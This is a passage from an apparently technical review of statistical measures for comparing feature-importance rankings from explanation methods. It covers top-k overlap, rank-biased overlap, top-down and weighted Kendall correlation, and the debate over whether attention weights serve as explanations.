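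If neither the decision nor the scores suggest a cut-off, the analyst can choose one before seeing how well the methods agree. A fixed proportion, such as the top 10% of features, keeps the expected overlap about the same across datasets of different sizes. A fixed number is easier to explain but has a different chance level in each dataset. Reporting a few other depths also helps. Hwang and colleagues mainly compared SHAP's top three features across repeated runs but also examined the top one and top two. On their large credit dataset, the rankings were unstable at all three depths, so the instability did not depend on the choice of k = 3.

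### The overlap curve

An analyst can avoid relying on a single cut-off by plotting the corrected overlap for every k from 1 to n − 1. Kuncheva illustrates this with two hypothetical rankings of ten features.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Overlap | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
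| Corrected overlap | −0.11 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.11 |

The raw overlap is highest at k = 9, where the corrected overlap is negative. Each method's top nine leaves out a different feature. The observed overlap is 0.89, slightly less than the average of 0.90 for randomly chosen sets of nine features.

The right-hand end of the curve shows whether the methods agree on the least important features, because the corrected overlap of two top-k sets equals that of the features they leave out. Kuncheva found this kind of agreement in a 57-feature dataset for detecting spam email. Repeated runs of the selection procedure agreed on the first feature, the frequency of the dollar sign, when she estimated accuracy from 100 data splits instead of ten. They also fairly consistently selected words such as "you" and "your" last. Agreement was lower just after the first feature.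 A single value of k would have missed most of this pattern.

To show what chance would produce, the analyst can add a permutation band by keeping one ranking fixed, shuffling the other perhaps 10,000 times, and computing the corrected overlap at every k after each shuffle. The band covers the middle 95% of the shuffled values at each k. At a single k, the hypergeometric distribution gives the chance range exactly, so shuffling is useful mainly for questions about the whole curve. With 72 features and a k near the middle of the list, the band runs from about −0.23 to 0.23. For small k it is lopsided, because the corrected overlap can't fall far below zero.

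If two rankings are unrelated, their overlap curve has at most a 5% chance of lying outside the band at any given k, but a higher chance of lying outside it at some k. A curve that leaves the band at one value of k is therefore weak evidence that the rankings agree.

Choosing the k with the best result can overstate agreement between rankings. In Kuncheva's example, an analyst who picked k = 5 after seeing the results would report a corrected overlap of 0.60, while one who had chosen k = 4 in advance would report 0.17. Even at k = 5, two random rankings would share at least four of their top five features 10% of the time, and this probability does not account for the search over nine values of k. If an analyst tests every k from 5 to 10 at the 5% level and reports the best result, the false-positive rate can be as high as 30%. The actual rate is lower because top-k sets of similar size contain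 mostly the same features, but it can still be well above 5%.

Shuffling can correct for the search over k. For each shuffled ranking, the analyst finds the smallest hypergeometric probability over all the values of k under consideration. The share of shuffled rankings whose smallest probability is at or below the observed one is a valid p-value for the best k, provided that random shuffling is a suitable model of chance. The reported overlap is still too high on average because the analyst picked the largest value. Nogueira and colleagues raise a similar concern that researchers with many measures available could be drawn towards the one that makes their method look most stable.

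Readers cannot draw the curve for the age study's medical cohort, because Biccari and colleagues give the overlap only at k = 6 and the data are not public. They can draw it for the synthetic dataset, because its records and the code are available. Measures that combine agreement at many depths need no cut-off, but they require a choice of weights.

### Why random permutations are only a minimal test

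The hypergeometric distribution and the permutation band both assume that every order of the features is equally likely. Correlated features violate this assumption, as they do for rank correlation, because they tend to enter or miss the top k together.

In the earlier extreme case, both methods always keep the features together in 24 groups of three, so each top six consists of two complete groups. Two unrelated methods still share 0.5 features on average, but they can only share zero, three or six.

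| Shared features | Probability, independent features | Probability, groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 0.075 | 0.163 |
| At least 3 | 0.006 | 0.163 |
| At least 4 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

The probability of sharing three features is 27 times the value given by the hypergeometric distribution. The corrected overlap still averages zero, so correlation affects the hypergeometric test more than it affects this index.

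The age study's filtering removed groups of features as strongly correlated as these but left weaker correlations, so the true probabilities probably lie between the two columns. This makes the average of about two shared features between gradient attribution and PCA even weaker evidence of agreement. For rollout and gradient attribution, an average of three shared features at one depth could be due to chance in the extreme case, but chance would still be unlikely to produce an average above four.

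Shuffling whole groups of correlated features improves on shuffling single features because it preserves the tendency of related features to move together. However, it requires a threshold for forming groups, and groups of unequal size are harder to swap.

A more demanding test repeats the analysis on models that cannot have learned the real relationship. The analyst shuffles the ages among the training records, retrains the model, computes both rankings and records their overlap. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of overlaps that preserves the architecture, the correlations between features and anything else the two methods share. If the real overlap is no higher than these values, the agreement may come from the data or the architecture rather than from what the model learned about age. The test takes a lot of computation, and a model trained on shuffled ages has so little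 to learn that its attention may resemble an untrained model's. Comparing the two methods on untrained models takes less computation. Biccari and colleagues computed rollout rankings for untrained models but did not compare them with gradient rankings, and they name suitable random-model baselines as a priority for further work.

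## Measures that give more weight to the top ranks

Top-k overlap weights the top k ranks equally and ignores the rest, while Spearman's correlation weights all n ranks equally. Statisticians and search-engine researchers have developed measures between these extremes, with weights that fall gradually from the first rank to the last. Most of these measures therefore need no cut-off but still depend mainly on the top of the list.

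The main example is again a pair of rankings of 72 features that share the same top six. Here the top six are also in the same order, and the other 66 features are in random order in each ranking. Spearman's ρ averages 0.23 for such a pair.

### Top-down correlation

Iman and Conover introduced top-down correlation in 1987 to compare rankings of important variables. It replaces each rank with a Savage score and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. The Savage score of rank i is

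S_i = 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n

The scores of ranks i and i + 1 differ by 1/i, so the difference is 1 between the first and second ranks but only 1/71 between ranks 71 and 72. With 72 features, the first rank has a score of 4.86, the sixth 2.58 and the last 0.01.

Savage scores always add up to n, which simplifies the correlation. WaveMetrics' *StatsWRCorrelationTest*, the manual page for a statistics command, gives it as

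r_TD = (Σ S_A S_B − n) / (n − S_1)

where S_A and S_B are a feature's Savage scores in the two rankings and the sum runs over all features. In the main example, the top six features add 73.4 to the sum. The other 66 have an average score of 0.78 and a random order, so they add 66 × 0.78², or about 40.2. The expected top-down correlation is (113.6 − 72)/67.1 = 0.62.

For unrelated rankings, r_TD has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.12, as does Spearman's ρ. The shared top six therefore raises r_TD by about five standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for ρ. Most of the increase comes from which features are in the top six, since r_TD is still 0.57 if the methods order those six at random.

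Given the mean overlaps between rollout and gradient attribution in the age study, and an otherwise random order, the expected top-down correlation (r_TD) would be between 0.26 and 0.43, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for Spearman's ρ. Top-down correlation would probably have shown the agreement that Spearman's correlation did not show.

Theers's *A Measure of Top-Down Correlation*, the help page for an R function, reproduces an example from Iman and Conover's paper in which two analyses rank 20 variables. The analyses agree on which variables rank first and fourth, swap the second and third, and differ widely on most of the others. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings is 0.28, and the top-down correlation r_TD is 0.73.

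Because r_TD weights the top ranks so steeply, a high value can depend on very few features. If two methods agree only on which of 72 features comes first and order the rest at random, the expected r_TD is already 0.23, the same as the expected ρ of two methods that agree on the entire top six. It helps to check whether those few features keep their ranks in repeated runs.

### Rank-biased overlap

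Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a weighted average of the top-d overlap at every depth d. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which can be incomplete and have only some items in common. If A_d is the overlap at depth d, then

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d

where d runs from 1 upwards and p is a number between 0 and 1. Once d exceeds n, both lists contain every feature and A_d is 1.

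The weights model a reader who starts at the top of the list and, after each item, continues to the next with probability p. This reader looks at 1/(1 − p) items on average, or ten when p is 0.9. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) calls p the persistence.

At p = 0.9, the overlaps at depths 1 to 10 have 65% of the total weight. A feature in the top ten also counts towards the overlap at every greater depth, and including these contributions raises the weight of the first ten ranks to 86%.

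| p | Average depth | Weight on ranks 1 to 6 | RBO, unrelated rankings | RBO, same top six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99.6% | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 90% | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 72% | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 31% | 0.53 | 0.75 |

RBO is never negative, and its average for unrelated rankings is about 1/(n(1 − p)) unless p is very close to 1. An RBO value therefore can't be interpreted without p and n. For example, an RBO of 0.53 would be a clear sign of agreement at p = 0.9 but is the value expected by chance at p = 0.98.

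#### Tied features

Ties complicate RBO because a depth can fall in the middle of a tied group. Corsi and Urbano examined rankings from a long-running evaluation of web search engines and found that, on average, 77% of the submissions contained ties. Breaking the ties by document identifier inflated RBO, just as breaking them by column order inflates Spearman's correlation. They describe three ways to handle ties without breaking them:

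- Webber and colleagues' original method places all tied items at the top rank of their group, as in sports results.
- The a-variant averages over every possible order of the tied items. If three features are tied for ranks 4 to 6, each counts as two-thirds present at depth 5. This variant suits comparisons with a reference ranking.
- The b-variant also corrects for the information lost through ties, as τ_b does. It suits comparisons in which neither ranking is a reference.

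The b-variant would be appropriate if the rankings from PCA, rollout and gradient attribution contained ties, because none of them is a reference for the others.

#### RBO in a study of training data

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used RBO alongside Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. Training data attribution scores each training document by its contribution to a particular output. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned 35 models and compared 12 attribution methods on 1,000 random documents per model. Some methods used gradients, while others used the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words.

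The study clustered the methods by similarity under each measure. Across models and tasks, the clusterings from Spearman, Kendall and RBO correlated with one another at 0.57 to 0.61. Spearman clusterings from different models and tasks correlated with each other at 0.61, so giving more weight to the top ranks, as RBO does, hardly changed which methods appeared similar.

Schoenegger and Roth also fitted a logistic regression for each output. It used the difference between one method's scores for two random documents to predict which document the other method would score higher. For some pairs of methods, the regression was highly accurate even though the average rank correlation was negligible. The researchers conclude that a low average correlation need not rule out substituting one method for another.

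This contrast arises because a regression with one input and no intercept can only keep the other method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy is therefore close to the share of pairs in the same order or the share in the opposite order, whichever is larger. An average accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to an average absolute τ of about 0.5. If τ still averages near zero, it must be positive for some outputs and negative for others. This is a good reason to check the signs of correlations before averaging them, but it does not show that the methods agree in a way that rank correlation cannot detect. The substitute method would also need some scores from the original method to determine whether to reverse its order for each output.

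### Weighted Kendall correlation

Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, developed a weighted version of Kendall's τ after encountering much the same puzzle as the age study. He ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by several measures of their importance in the link network. The number of incoming links and PageRank put almost the same pages at the top, but the τ between the two rankings was only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links, τ fell to 0.31, which Vigna attributes to noise in the low ranks.

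Vigna's weighted τ gives each pair of features a weight equal to the sum of the reciprocals of their ranks. The pair at ranks 1 and 2 has a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, while the pair at ranks 71 and 72 has a weight of about 0.03. The weighted τ is the total weight of the pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the total weight of the pairs they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total weight of all pairs. Since a feature can have a different rank in each list, Vigna computes the value once with each list's ranks and averages the two.

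He adds the reciprocals because multiplying them would give almost no weight to the pair of features ranked first and last, although swapping those two would change the ranking drastically. Ties need no separate version of the measure, because a pair tied in either ranking counts neither for nor against agreement, and the denominator adjusts accordingly.

In the main example, the weighted τ is 0.55 and the ordinary τ is 0.16. On the Wikipedia data, weighting raised the correlation between incoming links and PageRank from 0.75 to 0.95. It also lowered the misleadingly high correlation between closeness, a measure based on distances between pages, and a related measure, harmonic centrality, from 0.92 to 0.28. Closeness had put obscure pages at the top. However, closeness and PageRank had a weighted τ of 0.65, which Vigna calls suspiciously high.

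The choice of weights affects these results. Vigna found that weights that fall logarithmically with rank gave values too close to the ordinary τ, while weights that fall with the square of the rank depended too much on the first few items. He also argues that exponentially falling weights, like those in RBO, are reasonable for short lists or when only the first items matter, but that in a large ranking they would give nearly all items almost no influence.

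The measures differ most in how they score changes near the top. Besides the main example, the table includes the earlier exchange of ranks 1 to 6 with ranks 7 to 12 and a case in which only the top two features change places.

| Difference between the rankings | Spearman's ρ | Top-down correlation | Weighted τ | RBO, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top six, random order below | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
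| Ranks 1–6 exchanged with 7–12 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Ranks 1 and 2 exchanged | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Top-down correlation and weighted τ remain high even when the two rankings share none of their top six features, because all twelve of those features stay near the top of both rankings. Only RBO falls sharply. It also drops by 0.10 when the top two features swap places, which is a large penalty if their scores are nearly equal.

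### Fagin's distance between top-k lists

Sometimes only the top k features of each ranking are available. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar introduced several distances for this case in *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003). One version gives every feature outside a method's top k the same rank, ℓ = (n + k + 1)/2, which is the average of ranks k + 1 to n, and then sums the absolute differences between the features' ranks in the two lists. Dividing this sum by kn and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity.

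With 72 features and k = 6, ℓ is 39.5. Two lists with the same six features in opposite orders have a total difference of 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 18, so their similarity is 1 − 18/432 = 0.96. Two lists that share only their first three features, in the same order, have a similarity of 0.52. The similarity is therefore close to plain overlap when k is small, with a slight adjustment for order.

Another version counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in opposite orders. It also adds a penalty, described in *Partial rankings* (2018), for each pair that is tied in one ranking but not in the other. A penalty of one half equals the average result of breaking those ties at random.

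*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning over Relational Databases* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) used the rank-difference version to compare four ways of scoring database columns. Two estimate Shapley values, one by averaging over random orders of the columns and the other with Kernel SHAP. A third replaces one column at a time with a baseline value and measures how much the predictions change. The fourth, mask learning, searches for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the predictions. The study tested two model architectures on eight prediction tasks, using databases with 21 to 140 columns.

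The methods generally agreed well when the model predicted a number and much less when it predicted a category. Mask learning often differed from the other three. Replacing single columns gave rankings similar to those from Shapley values in many cases and ran a median of 9.3 times faster than Kernel SHAP.

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues also report that agreement on the numerical tasks increased with k. Some of that increase comes from the measure itself. For unrelated rankings without ties, the expected similarity is approximately f − f²/3, where f is k/n, so it rises from 0.05 when k is 5% of the columns to 0.19 at 20% and 0.67 at 100%. With the full list, even an exact reversal has a similarity of 0.50.

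They treat scores within 1% of a method's score range as tied, which can raise the measured agreement further. The rule sensibly keeps negligible differences from affecting the ranking. But most columns had very low scores, and columns that both methods place in a large tied group at the bottom add little or nothing to the distance, like the shared zero pixels in the integrated-gradients example. This effect does not explain why the numerical tasks showed more agreement at the same k, unless their scores were also more concentrated near zero.

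The two Shapley estimates often agreed perfectly on the top columns but differed lower in the ranking. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so these differences mean that at least one has some estimation error. The researchers checked that each had converged and attributed the remaining differences to how the estimators work.

### Sequential rank agreement

Ekstrøm, Gerds and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists*, measure disagreement in ranks, so lower values mean closer agreement. For each feature in the top d of at least one list, they compute the standard deviation of its ranks across the lists. Pooling these standard deviations gives the sequential rank agreement at depth d. The method accepts any number of lists, and plotting the result against d shows the depth at which the lists stop agreeing.

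In the main example, the value is 0 down to depth six, jumps to about 13 ranks at depth seven and 20 at depth twelve, and ends at 18 for the full list. For two unrelated lists of 72 features, the value falls from about 29 at depth one to 21 at depth 72, whereas Ekstrøm and colleagues expect it to stay constant and high. It falls because a feature at the very top of one list can be much further away in the other than a feature in the middle can. The curve therefore needs a permutation band, as the overlap curve does.

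Ekstrøm and colleagues compute one band from shuffled lists and another from data with a shuffled outcome, as in the earlier test with shuffled ages. They tried both on four methods that rank 3,051 genes by association with leukaemia type in 38 samples. On the shuffled data, the methods agreed more closely with each other than random lists did, because they tend to pick the same accidental associations.

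Ekstrøm and colleagues also disagree with Fagin's treatment of missing ranks. If several lists omit the same feature, giving it the same average rank in each makes those lists appear to agree on it. They instead assign the missing ranks at random many times and average the results. This avoids the false agreement but assumes that the unseen order is random. When they applied this method to shortened lists of the leukaemia genes, at most the first one or two ranks showed more agreement than expected by chance.

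### Comparing scores instead of ranks

Correlating the scores instead of the ranks also reduces the influence of the tail. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) recommend Pearson's correlation over Kendall's, arguing that small differences in score can reorder unimportant features and that the relative sizes of the scores matter more than their exact order.

In one example, two methods score the seven words of a film review. The first gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores from 0.01 to 0.06. The second gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same low scores in reverse order. Kendall's τ is −0.43 and Pearson's correlation is 0.99. The methods agree on the word that matters most, but Pearson's correlation is high only because of that word and would be −1 without it.

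Jukić and colleagues then compared attribution methods on two language models and four datasets, and Pearson's correlation was generally higher than Kendall's τ. They take this as evidence that Kendall's τ penalises trivial differences. However, the two measures use different scales. On one dataset, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 and a τ of 0.43. Scores that follow a joint normal distribution with the same Pearson correlation would have a τ of 0.44, so the difference in scale accounts for nearly all of the gap. On a set of film reviews, another pair had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 and a τ of 0.68, lower than the 0.78 expected under a joint normal distribution. Something else, possibly noise among unimportant words, lowered τ in that case.

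The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. Jukić and colleagues tested whether a training penalty that keeps a network's internal representations distinct would make attribution methods agree more. For one model and dataset, Pearson's correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.70 while Kendall's fell from 0.52 to 0.48. On another dataset, Pearson's fell from 0.72 to 0.64 while Kendall's rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

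Cosine similarity is a less suitable alternative. It multiplies the two methods' scores for each feature, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the square roots of each method's sum of squared scores. Unlike Pearson's correlation, it does not subtract the means first. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2021) compared the attention weights of an image classifier's internal features with importance scores from two gradient-based methods. For most of the 10,000 test images, Kendall's τ was about 0.05 but the cosine similarity was above 0.7.

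Ye and colleagues interpret both values as weak consistency. A reader who expects unrelated scores to have a cosine near zero might see 0.7 as strong agreement, but two sets of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 already have a cosine of about 0.75. If r is Pearson's correlation and c_A and c_B are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores divided by their means, then

cosine = (1 + r c_A c_B) / √((1 + c_A²)(1 + c_B²))

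When scores are positive and nearly uniform, c_A and c_B are small and the cosine is close to 1 whatever the value of r. If the age study's rollout scores are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 19% of their mean. Two uncorrelated sets of scores with that spread would have a cosine of 0.97, and two perfectly negatively correlated sets would have a cosine of 0.93.

Pearson's correlation avoids this problem but may not help much in the age study. No feature in the rollout and PCA scores stands out as "great" does, so correlating the scores directly would probably give results similar to Spearman's.

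### Choosing a measure

The values for unrelated rankings in this table are averages for 72 features.

| Measure | What it rewards | Parameter | Unrelated rankings | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down correlation | Similar ranks, mainly for the first few features | None | 0 | Two complete rankings and a need for one figure |
| Rank-biased overlap | Shared features at every depth, mainly near the top | p | 0.14 at p = 0.9 | Incomplete lists, or lists with different items |
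| Weighted Kendall | The same order in pairs with a high-ranked feature | Weight function | 0 | Long rankings, especially with many ties |
| Fagin's similarity | Shared top-k features at similar ranks | k | 0.08 at k = 6 | Only the top k of each list is available |
| Sequential rank agreement | Small differences in rank (low values are better) | Depth d | 29 at d = 1, 21 at d = 72 | Several rankings, or finding where agreement ends |
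| Pearson on scores | Similar relative scores, mainly for extreme values | None | 0 | The sizes of the scores are meaningful |
| Cosine on scores | Similar scores, but also any two sets of positive scores | None | 0.75 for uniform scores from 0 to 1 | Only when scores average about zero |

One objection to top-weighted measures is that they move the choice of k into the weights. In RBO, the parameter p plays almost the same role as k. An analyst who expects readers to look at k features on average would set p to 1 − 1/k, which is 0.83 for six features. The expected RBO of unrelated rankings is then k/n, the same as the chance level of top-k overlap.

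Gradual weights make the score less sensitive to the choice of parameter. For the exchanged blocks, overlap jumps from 0 at k = 6 to 1 at k = 12, while RBO rises from 0.19 at p = 0.8 to 0.44 at p = 0.9 and 0.67 at p = 0.95. With this range, an analyst could still describe the same two rankings as mostly different or mostly similar, so p, like k, needs to be justified before anyone sees the results. Top-down correlation has no parameter to adjust because Iman and Conover fixed its weights, but those weights may not suit the number of features a particular reader will use.

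## What agreement between methods does and does not establish

The measures described so far compare rankings with each other, not with the model. They therefore cannot show whether a ranking is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relies on. Two methods can agree closely even if neither is faithful, and they can disagree even if one is.

### What follows from a shared head or a low correlation

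Suppose a method ranks a feature in its top six 60% of the time if the model relies on that feature, and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A top-six ranking then makes the odds that the model relies on the feature 12 times as high. If a second method with the same success rates also ranks the feature in its top six, the odds are multiplied by another 12, to 144 in total, but only if the two methods make their mistakes independently. If the second method always repeats the first one's mistakes, its agreement doesn't change the odds.

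Two methods that explain the same trained network may well share mistakes. One possible cause is feature scale. If the network takes raw laboratory values, a feature with large values produces large internal vectors, which can receive more attention. It also tends to lie further from the baseline, which increases its gradient attribution. Both effects can occur in a network with random weights, so both methods could rank the feature in their top six before the network has learned anything. Biccari and colleagues standardised their variables, which largely removes this cause but not others, such as accidental differences in the vectors that represent each feature.

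Even when two rankings are faithful to the model, they can mislead a reader about the world. Suppose a laboratory stored older participants' blood samples for longer, and storage changes the level of one metabolite. A model could use that metabolite to predict age, and both methods would correctly rank it highly. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from this that the metabolite changes with ageing.

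Two methods can both be accurate even if their rankings have a near-zero correlation over all features, because they describe different things. PCA describes the input data, attention rollout describes how attention passes through the model, and gradient attribution describes how the output depends on the input.

The low correlation in the age study shows that rollout and gradient attribution do not both accurately rank all 72 features by the same kind of importance. Two accurate rankings of the same quantity would differ only through noise, and the noise between seeds is too small to explain a correlation near zero. At least one ranking must measure something else, but the correlation cannot show which.

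### The dispute over attention in 2019

Researchers had already debated this kind of inference in work on language models, where many papers presented attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. For each text, they computed Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each of two other word scores: the gradient of the output and the change in output when they left the word out. They repeated the comparison with a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention averages the results. The table gives the lowest and highest mean τ across their datasets.

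| Comparison | Lowest mean τ | Highest mean τ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Attention and gradients, simpler network | 0.48 | 0.84 |

They based their conclusion on these correlations and two other tests. They shuffled the attention weights, and they searched for very different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. For one negative film review, shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

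The BiLSTM correlations are modest, but most are much higher than those in the age study. On a set of film reviews averaging 179 words, the mean τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37. For unrelated rankings of that length, τ has a standard deviation of 0.05. Two rankings that shared their entire top ten but were otherwise unrelated would have an expected τ of 0.11, so attention and gradients must also have agreed on part of the order below the top ten.

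#### The noise objection

Jain and Wallace themselves raised the objection that an arbitrary order among irrelevant words could lower τ, and they gave two replies.

Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 in correlation on average, except on one dataset of sentence pairs. Noise from irrelevant words should have lowered all these correlations equally. Attention also agreed with leave-one-out scores much better in the simpler network, by about 0.375 on average, although the texts contained the same irrelevant words.

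The replies show that gradients and leave-one-out scores order the words fairly consistently, but not that attention does. Noise in one ranking lowers only the correlations involving that ranking. If attention alone ordered the irrelevant words arbitrarily, gradients and leave-one-out scores would still agree with each other, and attention would agree poorly with both, which is the pattern Jain and Wallace observed. Their second reply has a similar weakness, because attention may just be less noisy in the simpler network. Comparing attention rankings from several training seeds would help settle the question.

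Jain and Wallace conceded that agreement might still be strong among the top k words. They thought this would be hard to check because it requires choosing k and computing a correlation between sets with different members. Top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap avoid the second problem.

#### Testing attention by removal

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention by setting some of a text classifier's attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest to add up to 1, and recording how the output changed. Without the rescaling, the vector representing the document would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

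Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But with their main architecture, neither removal changed the model's decision in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset. They therefore removed items one by one from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A ranking is better if the decision changes after fewer removals.

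Removing attention weights from largest to smallest often changed the model's decision after fewer removals than removing them in random order. Ranking the weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each one frequently required even fewer. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in more than half of the test documents. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

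Their method can show which of two disagreeing rankings better predicts changes in the output, which a correlation between the rankings cannot. However, its scope is narrower than that of Jain and Wallace's comparison because it tests the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, each of which may already combine information from many words.

### The case against agreement as a test

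In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) objected to judging attention by its agreement with other methods. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, on five language datasets with three seeds each, and explained 500 test examples per trained model. They used attention rollout on DistilBERT. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, Grad-SHAP (which builds on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT).

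| Pair of methods on DistilBERT | Lowest mean τ | Highest mean τ |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout and any other method | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Rollout agreed poorly with the attribution methods, but most of those methods agreed just as poorly with one another. On all five datasets, rollout had a higher correlation with DeepLIFT than integrated gradients did. Anyone who rejected rollout for disagreeing with DeepLIFT would therefore have to reject integrated gradients too.

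The table also supports the earlier point about shared mistakes. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet they hardly agreed. The methods that did agree share much of their calculation. High agreement in this experiment therefore indicated similar computation more than a common target.

The BiLSTM results are less favourable to the argument. On one set of film-review sentences, every pair of attribution methods had a τ of at least 0.44, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT reached 0.87. Attention had a τ of at most 0.14 with any of them. General disagreement among methods therefore cannot explain attention's low correlation with the others on this task.

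Neely and colleagues give two further reasons for abandoning the test. First, explanations that look alike can have uncorrelated rankings. For a sentence comparing a film to an insurance commercial, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but their average τ was 0.01. Second, there may be no single ideal ranking. If two sentences contradict each other because of one word in each, it is unclear which word should rank first.

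They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. This does not test faithfulness either, because people may prefer an explanation that highlights sensible words even if the model ignored them. *AGOP-IxG* rejects agreement between methods and plausibility to experts as standards because both are circular.

### A possible counterexample from tabular data

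Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, obtained a more favourable result for attention. They introduced FT-Transformer, which treats each feature as a token, as the age-prediction models do, but adds a special token for making the prediction. They scored each feature by the attention weight from this token to the feature, averaged over heads, layers and records. This is simpler than rollout because it does not multiply the layers' attention matrices.

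They then compared both this ranking and one from integrated gradients with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance falls when one feature's values are shuffled between records. On a housing dataset with eight features, the mean rank correlation with permutation importance was 0.81 for attention and 0.84 for integrated gradients. Gorishniy and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly across eight datasets with 8 to 136 features. Attention needs only one pass through the model per record, so they consider its performance good for the amount of computation it takes.

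This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and gradients would be, because shuffling a feature intervenes on the model's input. Gorishniy and colleagues add that similar performance does not make the attention and integrated-gradients rankings similar to each other. If two rankings have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

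For 0.81 and 0.84, this range runs from 0.36 to almost 1, so the two rankings must have agreed at least moderately on the housing data. But if a and b are both 0.70, the range includes zero. In the age study, rollout and gradient attribution could therefore each have a correlation of 0.70 with permutation importance and still be uncorrelated with each other.

Later descriptions can omit this distinction. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) summarises the experiment as a rank-correlation comparison of attention with integrated gradients and does not mention permutation importance, so a reader could easily conclude that the two rankings were alike.

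Recent work on rollout makes more limited claims. Biccari and colleagues accept the earlier criticism of attention as an explanation. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) extends their mathematics and restricts its results to the mixing of tokens. It also discusses attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention from many others. A feature whose token became a sink could have a high rollout score even if the prediction did not depend on that feature. Neither paper tests whether rollout identifies the features that a prediction depends on, so this remains open for the age-prediction models.

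### Tests with known true scores

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features matter. The May 2026 benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* has three artificial classification tasks with 20 features each. Five or six of the features affect the outcome, and the rest are noise. The results below are for three of the five methods on the linear task, averaged over four seeds.

| Method | Spearman with true scores | Share of true top five found | Share of total score on noise features |
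|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |

AGOP-IxG and LIME each lead on one of the first two measures, but by less than the variation between seeds, so neither is clearly better there. AGOP-IxG gives noise features a lower score, which is a more convincing advantage.

The Spearman values are also better than they look. The 15 noise features all have a true score of zero, so they tie for last place. A method that gives them slightly different scores cannot have a correlation above 0.76, even if it orders the five real features perfectly and ranks them above every noise feature. A correlation of 0.707 is close to this maximum, so comparing it with 1 would underestimate the method.

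The true scores describe the process that generated the data, which is not necessarily what the network learned. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted every training label, including those with random errors, so they had probably learned to use some noise features. A faithful method would then give those features some importance and score lower as a result. AGOP-IxG filters out directions in which the gradients vary little across the training data, which may help it recover the true process without making it more faithful to the network. The benchmark reduces this problem by scoring only correctly classified records, but a network can use noise features and still classify a record correctly.

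#### Removing features and retraining

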